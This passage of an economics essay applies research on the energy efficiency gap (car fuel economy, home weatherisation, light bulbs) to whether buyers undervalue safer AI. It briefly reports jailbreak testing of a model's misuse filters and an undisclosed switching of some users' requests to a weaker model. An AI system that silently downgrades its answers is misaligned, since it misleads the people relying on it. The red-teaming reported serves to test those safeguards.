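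The extra fuel cost much more than the fall in price. The average correction came to 0.0019 gallons a mile, or about 28 gallons a year for someone who drives 15,000 miles. At $3.50 a gallon, that is $100 a year for as long as the car lasts, so the fall in price covered only about the first three years.

At a discount rate of 4 percent, the researchers estimated γ at 0.38 for cars from the 2011 and 2012 model years and 0.15 for those from 2013. The published version, Gillingham and colleagues (2021), reports 0.39 and 0.16. A higher discount rate can reconcile some of the other studies with full valuation, but here it would have to be implausibly high, at about 80 percent a year with all the model years combined, to explain the price change.

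The higher of the two figures is probably more trustworthy. Hyundai and Kia had finished making the 2011 and 2012 cars, so they could not respond by building fewer. They were still making the 2013 cars, and if they did cut back, the price would have fallen by less than buyers' willingness to pay did. The sales data are too noisy to show whether they cut back, but Gillingham and colleagues calculate that γ for all the cars together would stay below 0.5 even if sales had changed by 5 percent in either direction.

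If the price fell partly because the scandal hurt the brands, the true response to fuel economy would be even smaller. But the researchers found a similar drop, $336, when they compared the affected cars only with other Hyundais and Kias. It is harder to know whether these buyers are typical. People who choose small, economical cars might care more than most about fuel, but they might also have less money, and Leard, Linn and Springel find that poorer households undervalue fuel savings more.

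The estimate of γ also depends heavily on how data from different cars are combined. Suppose that one car's lifetime fuel cost rises by $500 and another's by $2,000, and that the price of each car falls by $300. Dividing the average fall in price by the average rise in fuel cost gives a γ of 0.24. Least squares, the usual method for finding the single γ that best fits both cars, gives 0.18, because the car with the larger rise in fuel cost counts for more. The difference is far bigger with the Hyundai and Kia data. At a discount rate of 6 percent, the first method gives 0.39 to 0.95, depending on the model year, and least squares gives 0.17 to 0.42.

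Gillingham and colleagues think the second method is correct and suspect that the first has inflated other estimates, including those of Busse and colleagues. This can't fully explain the high estimates, because Sallee and colleagues used the second method and still got an estimate of 1.01.

Prices did not fall in proportion to the size of the correction, perhaps because many buyers noticed that the rating had got worse without working out by how much. If buyers reacted the same way to a corrected AI error rate, a correction from 1 to 1.2 percent might lower the price they would pay nearly as much as a correction from 1 to 3 percent.

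### Do buyers notice prices more than ratings?

The differences in the table may arise because fuel prices are more visible to buyers than fuel economy ratings. The three older studies rely on fuel prices, which drivers see on large signs several times a week, and find a γ of 0.55 or more in most versions. The study by Gillingham and colleagues relies on ratings, which are abstract numbers on a label, and finds less than 0.4. They suggest this difference in visibility as one possible reason for their low figure. A fully informed buyer would respond the same way to either kind of change, but someone with only a vague idea of what a rating means might not.

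This would be discouraging for AI, because buyers can see the price of a subscription on the website but can judge the quality of the answers from a test score at best.

Leard, Linn and Springel's study is the main reason for doubt. According to EPA's summary, it relies on changes in fuel prices, as the older studies do, yet its γ is only 0.22. An earlier version from 2019 used differences in engine technology, which are less visible than fuel prices, and also found mostly low values.

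The studies also differ in several ways at once, and six studies are too few to tell which difference explains their conflicting estimates. The high estimates come from data that end in 2008 and lean towards used cars, and the low ones come from new cars sold after the financial crisis. The difference between new and used cars can't explain everything, because Busse and colleagues find a γ of 0.75 to 1.29 for new cars alone. The period, the statistical method or the kind of information buyers were reacting to might also matter.

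Sales data don't show what buyers considered, so some researchers ask them. Leard (2017), in *Consumer Inattention and Demand for Energy Cost Savings*, asked people how much attention they paid to fuel costs and had them choose between hypothetical cars. Both attention and willingness to pay for fuel savings varied from person to person. But people who care about fuel are more likely to pay attention to it, so even a strong correlation between the two would not show that getting other buyers to consider fuel costs would raise their γ. EPA notes that surveys of stated preferences often find much lower valuations than the recent studies of actual sales, and that researchers have not explored how much poor information or behavioural failures explain the low figures.

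Appliances are a useful comparison because their running costs are harder to see than a car's. A refrigerator's electricity is only one part of a monthly bill. Houde and Myers (2021), in *Are Consumers Attentive to Local Energy Costs?*, used the fact that the same appliance costs more to run where electricity is more expensive. They compared how shoppers responded to these local running costs and to purchase prices, and found strong evidence against a γ of zero, which would mean that shoppers ignore running costs, even though few people could state those costs from memory.

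In earlier work on appliances, Houde and Myers found that people differ widely in how they respond to energy costs. An average γ of 0.5 could mean that everyone counts half the saving, or that half count all of it and the rest count none. A subsidy would be much harder to target in the second case.

### Fleets and professional buyers

Businesses might weigh future fuel savings more accurately than households do. A company that buys 500 vans has more money at stake than a family buying one car, and it can pay someone to calculate the savings. Private companies and government agencies account for about 15 to 20 percent of demand for new vehicles in the United States, according to *The Effect of Fuel Price Changes on Fleet Demand* (2017).

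In the published version of that study, Leard, McConnell and Zhou (2019) find that fleets are no more responsive to fuel prices than households. When fuel goes up by $1 a gallon, the average fuel economy of the new vehicles that fleets buy rises by 0.33 miles per gallon, and the figure for households is similar. Among fleets, rental companies respond strongly, while other businesses and governments hardly respond at all.

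It is surprising that rental companies lead other buyers in counting fuel savings, because their customers usually pay for the fuel. They probably do so because they later sell the cars. When fuel is expensive, second-hand buyers pay less for cars that use a lot of it, so a rental company that ignored fuel use would lose money.

These results measure how much buyers respond to fuel prices, which is not quite the same as γ. A plumber may not respond to higher fuel prices because he still needs a van and may already have chosen the right one. Adenbaum, Copeland and Stevens (2019), in *Do long-haul truckers undervalue future fuel savings?*, measure γ more directly for truck owners, whose business depends on diesel. They find that the owners are willing to pay only about 30 percent of what extra fuel efficiency would save.

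Sallee and colleagues sorted cars by who was selling them at auction, and found a γ of 0.86 for former fleet cars and 0.70 for cars from manufacturers. These figures reflect what dealers paid for the cars, and through the dealers what ordinary drivers would pay. They don't measure how fleets choose vehicles, though they are often mistakenly cited in this discussion. EPA, for example, reports that the study found modest undervaluation among fleet operators and manufacturers "making large-scale purchases". The researchers also suspect that these cars had been used in unusual ways, which would distort their estimates of how much driving each had left.

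So there is little reason to assume that firms buying AI will count future savings more fully than individuals do. The rental companies' example gives even less reason to expect this, because it depends on resale. A firm that cancels its AI subscription has nothing to resell, so choosing the less reliable product won't lower the resale price it gets.

### What range is defensible?

Every study in the table finds that prices respond to fuel costs, and Houde and Myers find the same for appliances, so a γ of zero is not defensible. At ordinary discount rates, serious studies support values from about 0.2 to 1.

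The evidence that buyers fully value future savings is strongest for used cars with less than 100,000 miles. Undervaluation is best supported for old cars, trucks and new cars sold since about 2010, where all three studies in the table estimate γ below 0.8 at discount rates of up to 7 percent. The first premise therefore holds for some buyers in some markets, but nobody has shown that it holds for buyers in general.

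That range is wide enough to reverse a buyer's decision. A buyer offered $600 of fuel savings for an extra $400 will accept if γ is 0.76 and refuse if it is 0.54. The value of γ also affects the case for regulation. If it is as low as Leard, Linn and Springel estimate, most of the social benefit of American fuel economy standards between 2012 and 2022 comes from correcting buyers' neglect of their own fuel savings.

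We can't use any of these estimates as the γ of AI buyers. Among cars alone, γ falls from about 1 to 0.3 as mileage rises past 100,000, and there is no principled way to decide which car buyers a firm choosing a chatbot most resembles. Unlike petrol, AI errors also have no published price, so researchers would have to estimate their cost, and an error of a factor of two in that estimate would change γ by the same factor.

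The method would also need to change. Hyundai had a fixed number of 2012 Elantras to sell, so the bad news lowered their price. An AI supplier has no stock to clear. If an evaluator announced that a supplier's model made twice as many errors as people had thought, the supplier could keep its price and lose customers, or release a corrected model the following week. To estimate γ, a researcher would need to measure how many customers left before the fix and how many leave when the price rises by a known amount.

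## Rational reasons to refuse the better product

Every estimate of γ compares what buyers paid with what an analyst thinks they would have saved. If the analyst overstates the saving or leaves out a cost, a sensible refusal will look like a mistake. Sceptics think such errors account for much of the energy efficiency gap, and similar errors could make buyers appear to undervalue safer AI.

### Savings that fall short

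Since 1976, the US government's Weatherization Assistance Program has paid to insulate poor households' homes, seal draughts and improve heating. Allcott and Greenstone use the programme to test whether efficiency pays. Across 38 evaluations, the average job cost $2,600 and saved about $260 a year. If the savings last ten years, they only cover the cost. If they last 20, the return is 7.8 percent a year, which is decent but modest.

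Those evaluations mostly compared gas bills before and after the work, so other changes in the household could have distorted the results. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, ran an experiment instead. They could not bar anyone from a federal programme, so they randomly chose a quarter of about 30,000 Michigan households that seemed eligible and urged them to apply. Their canvassers made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, helped with the paperwork, and sometimes drove people to the programme's offices. About 6 percent of the chosen households had their homes weatherised, compared with less than 1 percent of the rest.

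People who put up with the paperwork may differ from people who don't, so the researchers compared the whole encouraged group with the whole control group. Suppose the encouraged group's energy use falls by 1 percent relative to the other group's. Only an extra 5 percent of its homes had the work done, so each of those homes must have cut its use by about 20 percent. That is roughly the saving the researchers found. (The method assumes that the visits and phone calls did not save energy by themselves. Encouraged households that never got the work showed no change, which supports the assumption.)

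A 20 percent saving is substantial, but the engineering model used to select the work had predicted more than three times as much. At Michigan prices, the actual saving was about $233 a year. Discounted at 6 percent over 16 years, that is worth about $2,350, half of what the work cost. Even at 3 percent over 20 years, it would cover only about three-quarters of the cost.

Fowlie and colleagues measured the temperature in 688 homes to check whether families had used the cheaper heat to keep their homes warmer, a benefit that wouldn't show up in their bills. The weatherised homes were about 0.65 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, a difference small enough to be chance. After allowing for this warmth, they calculate that a household paying for the work itself would have earned a return of −2.3 percent a year.

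They conclude that, for home retrofits, there may not be much of a gap to explain, which seems right. They also cite a later evaluation by Allcott and Greenstone, which found that gas savings were only 29 percent of what was predicted. But low returns can't explain why only about 15 percent of the encouraged Michigan households applied, because those households would have paid nothing and saved $233 a year. Fowlie and colleagues suggest that people disliked the application process, expected little benefit, or doubted that their applications would succeed.

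For AI, a safety score takes the place of the engineering forecast. Suppose the firm in the earlier worked example expects to save $1,000 a month based on the supplier's tests. If the real saving were 30 percent of that, as in Michigan, the safer version would be worth $300 minus the $200 hidden cost, or $100. The firm would be right to refuse to pay an extra $600 for it. An analyst who trusted the tests and saw that the firm would pay only $100 would calculate a γ of 0.3 and blame the firm.

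Buyers of Claude Fable 5 had limited evidence by which to judge it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in June 2026 with filters to stop people from using it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the filters on almost any request, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also cautioned that the tasks in one of its tests were mostly simple and unlike real cyber work. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not evaluate the model fully, because its safeguards caused some of their prompts to be refused or passed to a weaker model.

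Safety tests can be unreliable, and even a sound test may not resemble a particular firm's work. A firm could find out whether the safer version reduces its own errors by running an experiment like Michigan's, which would be easier to do with AI. It could give the safer version to half its teams at random and compare how many errors from each half reached customers over the next few months.

### Costs the figures leave out

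Since 1976 the US Department of Energy has funded teams of university engineers who visit small and medium-sized factories and recommend ways to save energy, for free. *Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) studied nearly 40,000 of these recommendations. The average project cost $7,400 and would save $5,600 a year, so it would pay for itself in about 16 months. The factories carried out 53 percent of the projects and turned down the rest.

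Most factories seem to have wanted their money back within one or two years, equivalent to a discount rate of 50 to 100 percent. Surveyed managers say they apply the same rule to other investments, so it does not reflect any special neglect of energy. But no plausible discount rate explains why the factories also turned down about 30 percent of the projects that would pay for themselves almost immediately. Either the engineers had missed some costs or the managers were passing up good projects.

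Allcott and Greenstone choose the first explanation. They cite Anderson and Newell's study as finding that nearly half of the projects were refused because of costs and risks that the engineers had not counted. Anderson and Newell themselves are much less definite. Allcott and Greenstone's three examples (a lack of staff, inconvenience to personnel, and a suspected risk to equipment) together account for at most 10 percent of the refusals with a recorded reason. The most common answer, at 27 percent, was that the firm was still considering the project. Anderson and Newell classify 93 percent of the refusals as possibly economic, but also 82 percent as possibly institutional, for instance because a plant manager needed approval from the finance chief.

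Hidden costs are easier to see with Fable 5, because Anthropic offered the same underlying model in two versions at the same price. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 used separate AI systems, called classifiers, to screen each request and pass suspicious ones to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. In the model of the buyer's choice, the extra price c was zero, so a law-abiding customer could lose only through the hidden cost ξ. However, only selected organisations could get Mythos 5, so we cannot tell from sales figures which version customers in general would have chosen.

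Anthropic reported at launch that the filters intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that performance in the other sessions was effectively the same as Mythos 5's. That figure includes justified interventions, so mistaken interventions affected a smaller share of sessions. The filters caused most of the trouble, as the model itself very rarely refused harmless requests in Anthropic's tests.

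The cost varied widely between firms, however. Fable 5 initially passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, including many harmless ones. Suppose each switch costs a firm $4 in poorer work. With 1,000 sessions a month, an accounting firm that has 5 percent of them switched loses $200, while a biotech company that has 60 percent switched loses $2,400. The biotech company would be sensible to refuse a version that saved it $1,000 in errors, even at no extra price.

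Some drawbacks were unrelated to the quality of the answers. Anthropic required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, so some outside evaluators withheld their private test questions. Customers also pay for some blocked requests, including those that the biology filter stops before the model has answered. Anthropic says it charges for these to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters. When customers asked for help developing advanced AI models, Fable 5 at first switched them to a weaker model without telling them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to make these switches visible after researchers complained.

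Drawbacks like these can shrink quickly. Two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter that cut biology-related switches by about 85 percent. This mainly helped people with everyday health and study questions. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research, so the biotech company might have noticed little change.

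There is some evidence that customers cared. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. That is one founder's impression, and it doesn't show how many customers left. But such a reaction would be rational, because honest customers gain almost nothing from filters against misuse, and a hidden drawback like this pushes their willingness to pay for the filters below zero.

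### What buyers give up

Car makers can use a better engine to save fuel or to make the car faster. Between 1980 and 2014 Honda doubled the Civic's horsepower without changing its fuel economy. A buyer who turns down the economical version may prefer the speed.

In the working-paper version of *How Much Do Consumers Value Fuel Economy and Performance?*, Leard, Linn and Zhou (2017) used data on about 535,000 purchases and leases of new vehicles to estimate how much buyers value acceleration. Buyers were willing to pay about $1,100 to reach 60 miles an hour one second sooner. They would pay about three times as much for a gain in performance as for the gain in fuel economy that the same technology could have provided.

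These buyers have a γ of 0.54, which means they pay 54 cents for a dollar of fuel savings. If they pay three times as much for the performance they could have instead, that performance is worth about $1.60 to them. They would still choose the faster car if they valued the fuel savings at the full dollar, so γ can be well below 1 even when the buyer has chosen correctly.

Counting performance also changes the estimated effect of regulation on consumers. Leard, Linn and Zhou calculate that tightening fuel economy standards by 1 percent makes consumers better off by 0.6 percent per vehicle if one ignores performance, and worse off by 0.4 percent if one includes it. In the published version (2023), they conclude that the net private benefit of the recent standards was about zero.

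Car buyers describe their priorities differently. The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, which promotes efficiency, asked them to choose the features that mattered most to them from a list of 19 (ACEEE 2018). Fifty-nine percent chose fuel economy, and 29 percent chose performance or acceleration. Some may have given the answer that sounded responsible. But the results can also both be right, because a buyer may care more about fuel economy overall and still pay more for a little extra acceleration.

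Whether safer AI involves the same sacrifice depends on the kind of safety. Models usually give fewer wrong answers as they become more capable, as when a model that is better at arithmetic makes fewer arithmetic mistakes. But filters against misuse can make a model less useful. A biologist who used Fable 5 in June 2026 got a weaker model's answers to most biology questions.

This also makes purchases hard to interpret. Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. A firm that bought it may have wanted the capability and put up with the filters, so the purchase would not show that the firm valued safety.

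### Different buyers, and the value of waiting

A product's average saving can be large even if many people would lose money by buying it. Gilbert Metcalf and Kevin Hassett estimated that attic insulation earned American households an average return of about 10 percent a year, and that a quarter of households earned more than 13.5 percent. Allcott and Greenstone infer that households without insulation would earn less than those that already have it, because the people with the most to gain will have bought it first.

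The Michigan experiment found no evidence that reluctant households had less to gain from weatherisation, although the idea is plausible. The households that needed encouragement cut their energy use by about 20 percent. In a separate comparison of households that had applied to the programme, weatherisation reduced energy use by 8 to 10 percent. Fowlie and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from errors in the data more than from a real difference between the groups.

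Refusing can also be sensible because of timing. Gerarden and colleagues list "option value", the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, among the possible explanations for the gap. Suppose insulation costs $2,600 and, depending on gas prices next year, will save either $4,000 or $1,600 in present value, with equal probability. The average saving is $2,800, so buying now gains $200 on average. A household could instead wait a year and then buy only if gas prices are high. That gives it an even chance of gaining $1,400, which is worth about $650 today at a 7 percent discount rate, so it does better by waiting even though buying now would be profitable on average.

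Falling AI prices give buyers another reason to wait. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, or roughly 19 percent a month. The firm that values the safer version at $800 a month refuses to pay an extra $1,200 for it. If the extra price fell at that rate, it would drop below $800 in two months, and the firm would buy.

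But Epoch AI measured the cost of capability, and the cost of safety may not fall as fast. Cheaper computing should lower the price of the safer version if the extra cost comes from a second model checking every answer, but it won't if the extra cost comes from people reviewing the answers.

Waiting also makes less sense for a subscription than for insulation. A firm that would gain $200 a month from the safer version can subscribe now and switch when something better appears. Option value matters mainly when switching is expensive. If connecting the new version to the firm's software takes $1,500 worth of a programmer's time, the firm needs seven and a half months to earn that back, so it should skip the product if it expects to replace it within six.

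### The reply from ACEEE

In *Comments on "Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?"*, ACEEE researchers Nadel and Langer (2012) accuse Allcott and Greenstone of choosing the figures that make efficiency look worst. They point out that the review of 38 weatherisation evaluations assumed savings would last 20 years and used a discount rate of 2.9 percent. On those assumptions, a $2,600 job saves about $3,900 in present value.

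The evidence for the 20-year life is a study from Seattle, where savings in the sixth year were still 86 percent of those in the first. That is good evidence that the savings last, but it also shows that they fade. If they keep fading at that rate, the $3,900 falls to about $3,100. At a discount rate of 7 percent, it falls to roughly $2,300, and the job no longer pays for itself.

The dispute depends on the discount rate. A government can reasonably use a low rate to judge its own spending, but a poor family that would have to borrow the money is not making a mistake by using a higher one. The later Michigan results also weaken Nadel and Langer's case, because the work there lost money even at a 3 percent rate. Their complaint that Allcott and Greenstone left comfort out of the calculation still has some merit, because Fowlie and colleagues counted warmer rooms but not fewer draughts at the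 same temperature.

Nadel and Langer deny that there is much hidden cost in cars, because regulators held performance constant when they estimated how much fuel new technology could save. Leard, Linn and Zhou's results suggest that this approach overlooks a loss to buyers. Without tighter standards, manufacturers would have kept making cars faster, so buyers of a car with unchanged performance have still missed out on that improvement.

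Nadel and Langer have a stronger case on the cost of efficiency standards. Allcott and Greenstone cite an estimate that standards cut carbon emissions at $60 a ton, five times the cost of a carbon tax. That estimate assumes a discount rate of 20 percent. At 5 percent, the same researchers found that appliance standards cost only $7 a ton, which is cheaper than the tax. Both results depend on the point in dispute, because the 20 percent rate assumes that buyers' apparent impatience is rational, while the 5 percent rate assumes that much of it is a mistake.

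### Can hidden costs explain anything?

Allcott and Greenstone recognise a danger in how some analysts on their own side of the debate reason. These analysts argue that buyers are well informed, so if they refuse efficient products, the hidden costs must be large. This argument can explain away any refusal, so no evidence could count against it.

The algebra shows why. A firm that refuses to pay an extra $600 for a saving of $1,000 reveals only that

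γ × 1,000 − ξ < 600

A firm that refuses the better product may count the whole saving (γ = 1) but face a hidden cost, ξ, of more than $400, or it may face no hidden cost but have a γ below 0.6. Its refusal looks the same in both cases, so assuming that ξ is zero is as unjustified as assuming that γ is 1. A third possibility is rational inattention, where the firm ignores the saving because working it out would cost more than it expects to gain.

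Researchers can distinguish hidden costs from undervaluation by measuring ξ separately or by finding a case in which it doesn't change. In the Hyundai and Kia correction, only the published ratings changed, so hidden costs cannot explain the low γ there. Hidden costs therefore cannot account for all of the undervaluation in the energy research, though they may account for a good deal of it.

The Michigan researchers found a way to measure one hidden benefit directly. If a family keeps its home warmer after weatherisation, the extra warmth must be worth at least what the family now pays for it. It must also be worth no more than it would have cost before the work, because the family chose to do without it then. These limits on the benefit hold whatever the family thinks about insulation.

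Part of ξ would be easier to measure for AI. A firm could send a month of old requests to both versions and have its staff mark the answers without knowing which version produced them. It could then count the harmless requests each version refused and estimate the time each refusal would have wasted. This would give a figure for that part of ξ that doesn't depend on what anyone bought.

Anthropic's August update would allow a test with real customers. On a known date, it greatly reduced how often health questions were switched to the weaker model, and it hardly affected customers who never ask about biology. If use of Fable 5 then grew faster among medical firms than among law firms, the difference would measure how much customers respond to a hidden cost. Researchers could compare that with the response to a published drop in error rates. If customers responded strongly to a dollar of hidden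 cost but barely to a dollar saved on errors, hidden costs would not explain the difference, and a γ below 1 would be the likelier reason.

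## Behavioural reasons to refuse the better product

A low γ shows that buyers act on only part of a saving, but not why. Allcott (2014), in *Paternalism and Energy Efficiency*, shows that different mistakes can produce the same γ. Take a car that will save its owner $600 in fuel. γ is 0.5 if every buyer believes the saving is only $300 (misperception). It is also 0.5 if half the buyers count the full $600 and the other half never think about fuel (inattention), or if every buyer knows about the $600 and thinks about it in the showroom, but counts only half of it because it isn't money today (present bias).

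The remedy depends on the cause. Correct figures should help buyers who misperceive the saving, and a prominent reminder should help those who overlook it. Neither would help a present-biased buyer much, because that buyer already knows the figure.

### Present bias

Present bias differs from a high discount rate, which marks down each further year of waiting by the same percentage. A present-biased buyer also multiplies every future cost and benefit once by a fraction, β (beta). With a β of 0.6, the $600 saving feels like $360, so the buyer refuses to pay an extra $400 now for the efficient car. If the same person is planning to buy a car next year, β shrinks the $400 as well, to $240, and the efficient car looks worth it. When next year comes, the $400 is due immediately and the buyer backs out again.

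There isn't much evidence that this drives energy choices. Allcott points out that people who can borrow or draw on savings don't have to give up anything today to pay a higher price. People who know they lack self-control should also want help in sticking to their plans. On stickK.com, a website where users make binding contracts with themselves, weight loss accounted for 35 percent of the contracts and "green initiatives" for 0.3 percent. (This test misses people who don't realise they have the problem.)

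Leard measured discount rates directly. Drivers who had ignored fuel costs when they bought their car would pay 31 percent less for an engine that saved $2,000 over five years than drivers who had calculated those costs. Discount rates averaged 14.9 percent in the first group and 13.0 percent in the second, a difference that would explain a gap of only about 5 percent. But Leard cites one study that links present bias to low demand for efficient products, so present bias may still be part of the explanation.

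Present bias seems more likely to make people switch off a safety check than refuse a higher subscription price. A firm that pays for its AI by monthly invoice faces both the bill and the errors in the near future, so present bias has little effect on how it weighs them. Effort can't be deferred by borrowing, as spending can. If an AI agent asks its user to confirm each payment, the user is bothered now to avoid a fraud that is weeks away and might never happen.

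### Misperceived quantities

American car labels give fuel economy in miles per gallon, and the scale misleads people. Over 10,000 miles, a car that gets 10 miles to the gallon burns 1,000 gallons, one that gets 20 burns 500, and one that gets 40 burns 250. Going from 10 to 20 miles per gallon therefore saves 500 gallons, while going from 20 to 40 saves only 250.

Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University found in 2008 that people assume fuel use falls at an even rate as miles per gallon rise, according to EPOnline's *Duke Study* (2008). People judged fuel use correctly much more often when they saw gallons per mile instead, RealClimate (2008) reports.

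This "MPG illusion" can make buyers overvalue efficiency as well as undervalue it. A buyer who assumes that fuel use falls in a straight line, from 1,000 gallons at 10 miles per gallon to 250 gallons at 40, expects each extra mile per gallon to save 25 gallons. That buyer thinks replacing a 10-mpg gas guzzler with an ordinary 20-mpg car saves 250 gallons, half the true figure (γ = 0.5), and replacing the ordinary car with a 40-mpg hybrid saves 500, twice the true figure (γ = 2).

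Other mistaken beliefs about fuel also include both overestimates and underestimates. In a national survey, Allcott asked car owners what they spent on fuel and what they would have spent with their second-choice car. Their answers varied greatly, and many wrongly thought the two cars had the same fuel economy. On average, though, respondents underestimated the savings from the more efficient car only slightly, if at all.

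The AI counterpart might be a reliability score. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts the number of failures in 10,000 answers from 100 to 10, but buyers may undervalue that improvement because the two percentages look almost identical.

This is only a hypothesis, and the comparison with cars is weaker than it seems. Unlike equal steps in miles per gallon, which save different amounts of fuel, equal steps in a reliability score prevent equal numbers of failures. Going from 90 to 90.9 percent also prevents 90 failures in 10,000 answers. If each failure costs the buyer $5, both steps are worth $450, and the buyer is right to treat them alike.

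The illusion would matter more for an AI agent that has to get many steps right. Suppose a single mistake ruins the job and mistakes are independent. An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step will complete a 100-step job 37 percent of the time, while one that is 99.9 percent reliable will complete it 90 percent of the time. The same 0.9-point gain from 90 to 90.9 percent would make almost no difference, because both agents would almost always fail.

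Errors accumulate within ordinary answers too. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined AI replies from the development of a single piece of software. About 10 percent of the AI's explanations of how the code worked were wrong, and so were about 10 percent of its bug diagnoses. But a reply could contain several explanations or diagnoses, and 22 to 23 percent of replies had at least one error. A buyer who saw only the error rate for each part would expect far fewer replies with errors.

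### Rational inattention

Ignoring a saving can also be sensible. In a model by the economist James Sallee, which Allcott summarises, buyers give a feature more attention when it is more likely to affect their decision.

Someone who asks a chatbot 100 questions a month might have to choose between two products at the same price. One gets 2 percent of its answers wrong and the other 1 percent, but the buyer doesn't know which is which. If each error costs $5, the better product saves $60 a year. A guess has an even chance of being right, so finding out is worth $30 a year. If a proper comparison takes three hours and the buyer values an hour at $20, the comparison costs $60, so it makes sense to guess.

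Now suppose 10 million people do the same. Half of them end up with the worse product, and together they lose $300 million a year. If each of them had tested the products, they would have lost even more, $600 million worth of their time. But one tester could compare the products once and publish the result for a tiny fraction of either sum. So buyers can each be right to ignore a difference in safety and still lose a lot of money collectively. Suppliers also have less reason to improve a product if buyers won't notice.

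By contrast, a firm that gets 20,000 answers a month would save $1,000 a month with the better product, so it would recover the cost of three hours of testing almost immediately.

Car buyers seem to behave partly as Sallee's model predicts. In Allcott's survey, 40 percent of Americans said they had not thought about fuel costs at all when they last bought a vehicle. The share who had thought about them was 5.7 percentage points higher for each extra dollar per gallon that petrol cost at the time.

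This makes it harder to interpret estimates of γ that rely on fuel prices. Suppose one car costs $2,000 more to run than another and 60 percent of buyers take this into account, so the less efficient car sells for $1,200 less. Fuel prices then rise, which increases the difference in running costs to $2,500 and the share of buyers who consider it to 66 percent. The less efficient car now sells for $1,650 less. The price difference has grown by $450 for a $500 increase in running costs, so a researcher would report a γ of 0.9, even though about a third of buyers still ignore fuel. This may partly explain why several studies based on fuel prices found a much higher γ than the study of Hyundai and Kia's corrected ratings.

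### Experiments that inform buyers

If buyers refuse the better product out of ignorance, accurate information should change what they buy. Researchers can give accurate figures to a random half of buyers, make sure the buyers understand them, and compare their purchases with those of the other half. If the purchases differ, ignorance or inattention was affecting what people bought. If they don't, the likelier explanations are hidden costs, tastes, or a bias that information doesn't correct. This method also avoids a weakness of other estimates of γ, which is that researchers have to assume a discount rate.

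Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, tried this with light bulbs. Compact fluorescent bulbs (CFLs) used a quarter of the electricity of incandescent bulbs and lasted eight times as long, yet in 2010 they filled only 28 percent of the American home sockets that could take them. The researchers gave 1,533 people $10 each to spend on either one CFL or four incandescents. Most chose between the two packages at 15 combinations of prices, read two screens of information, and then made the same 15 choices again. The researchers then picked one of each person's choices at random and carried it out, charging the price and posting the bulbs.

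The treatment group learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a CFL, and had to answer a question about the difference. The control group read irrelevant facts, such as the number of light bulbs in American buildings.

When both packages cost the same, the information raised the CFL's share by 12 percentage points, to about 77 percent. It also raised average willingness to pay for the CFL by $2.30. So some buyers had not known about the savings or had not considered them. But $2.30 is small compared with a saving of $40, and almost a quarter of the informed buyers still chose incandescents when prices were equal. Part of the gap between $2.30 and $40 may exist because the price list stopped at $10. Among informed participants, 29 percent preferred the CFL at every price on the list, compared with 16 percent of the control group, and the experiment could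 not reliably measure how much more these participants would have paid.

More present-biased participants did not value CFLs any less, which is further evidence against short-sightedness. Allcott and Taubinsky also ran a separate experiment in the shops of a large home improvement chain, where information had no statistically significant effect. They could rule out an increase in the CFL's share of much more than 5 percentage points. Shoppers there may already have had other information, or too much else to think about.

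Car buyers have much more money at stake. Allcott and Knittel (2017), in *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, ran one experiment at seven Ford dealerships and another online. They used each shopper's own mileage to calculate fuel costs for the models the shopper was considering, then compared those costs with familiar purchases. Choosing a Ford Fiesta over a Crown Victoria might save enough for 8.7 tickets to Hawaii. Dealership customers also saw a screen that explained the MPG illusion. Months later, they asked shoppers what they had bought.

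The information had no measurable effect on the average fuel economy of the cars people bought, a result that Allcott and Knittel (2019) repeat in the published version. Among the 1,489 online buyers, the researchers could rule out an average increase of more than 0.29 miles per gallon, or 0.62 after they weighted the sample to resemble new-car buyers nationally. The dealership experiment, with 375 buyers, was less precise. The cars on people's shortlists often differed substantially in fuel economy, so a lack of options doesn't explain the result.

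This doesn't prove that car buyers are well informed. Only 48 percent of the dealership treatment group later said they remembered receiving the information, as did 16 percent of the control group, who hadn't received any. Some buyers may have forgotten it by the time they chose a car, or never trusted it. And if some buyers overestimate the savings while others underestimate them, accurate information will move their choices in opposite directions and may leave the average unchanged.

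Even so, the result makes it harder to blame inattention for all the undervaluation in Leard's survey, where only attentive drivers fully valued fuel savings.

### How well people judge AI errors

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that 70 percent of Americans surveyed in May 2025 said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. It is harder to judge how often a particular product makes them.

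Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of these with an adviser. Some participants had an AI adviser that always argued for the right answer, while others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unreliable AI persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the reliable one did no better.

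People tended to trust the AI at first and lost trust only when they saw it make mistakes. In one experiment, they relied on AI advisers 83 percent of the time and on human advisers 65 percent.

The questions were hard enough that participants could rarely check the answers. Real products are wrong much less often, which makes their error rates harder to learn. Someone who asks five questions of a system with a 1 percent error rate has a 95 percent chance of seeing no errors, so they would learn very little from feedback on those five answers.

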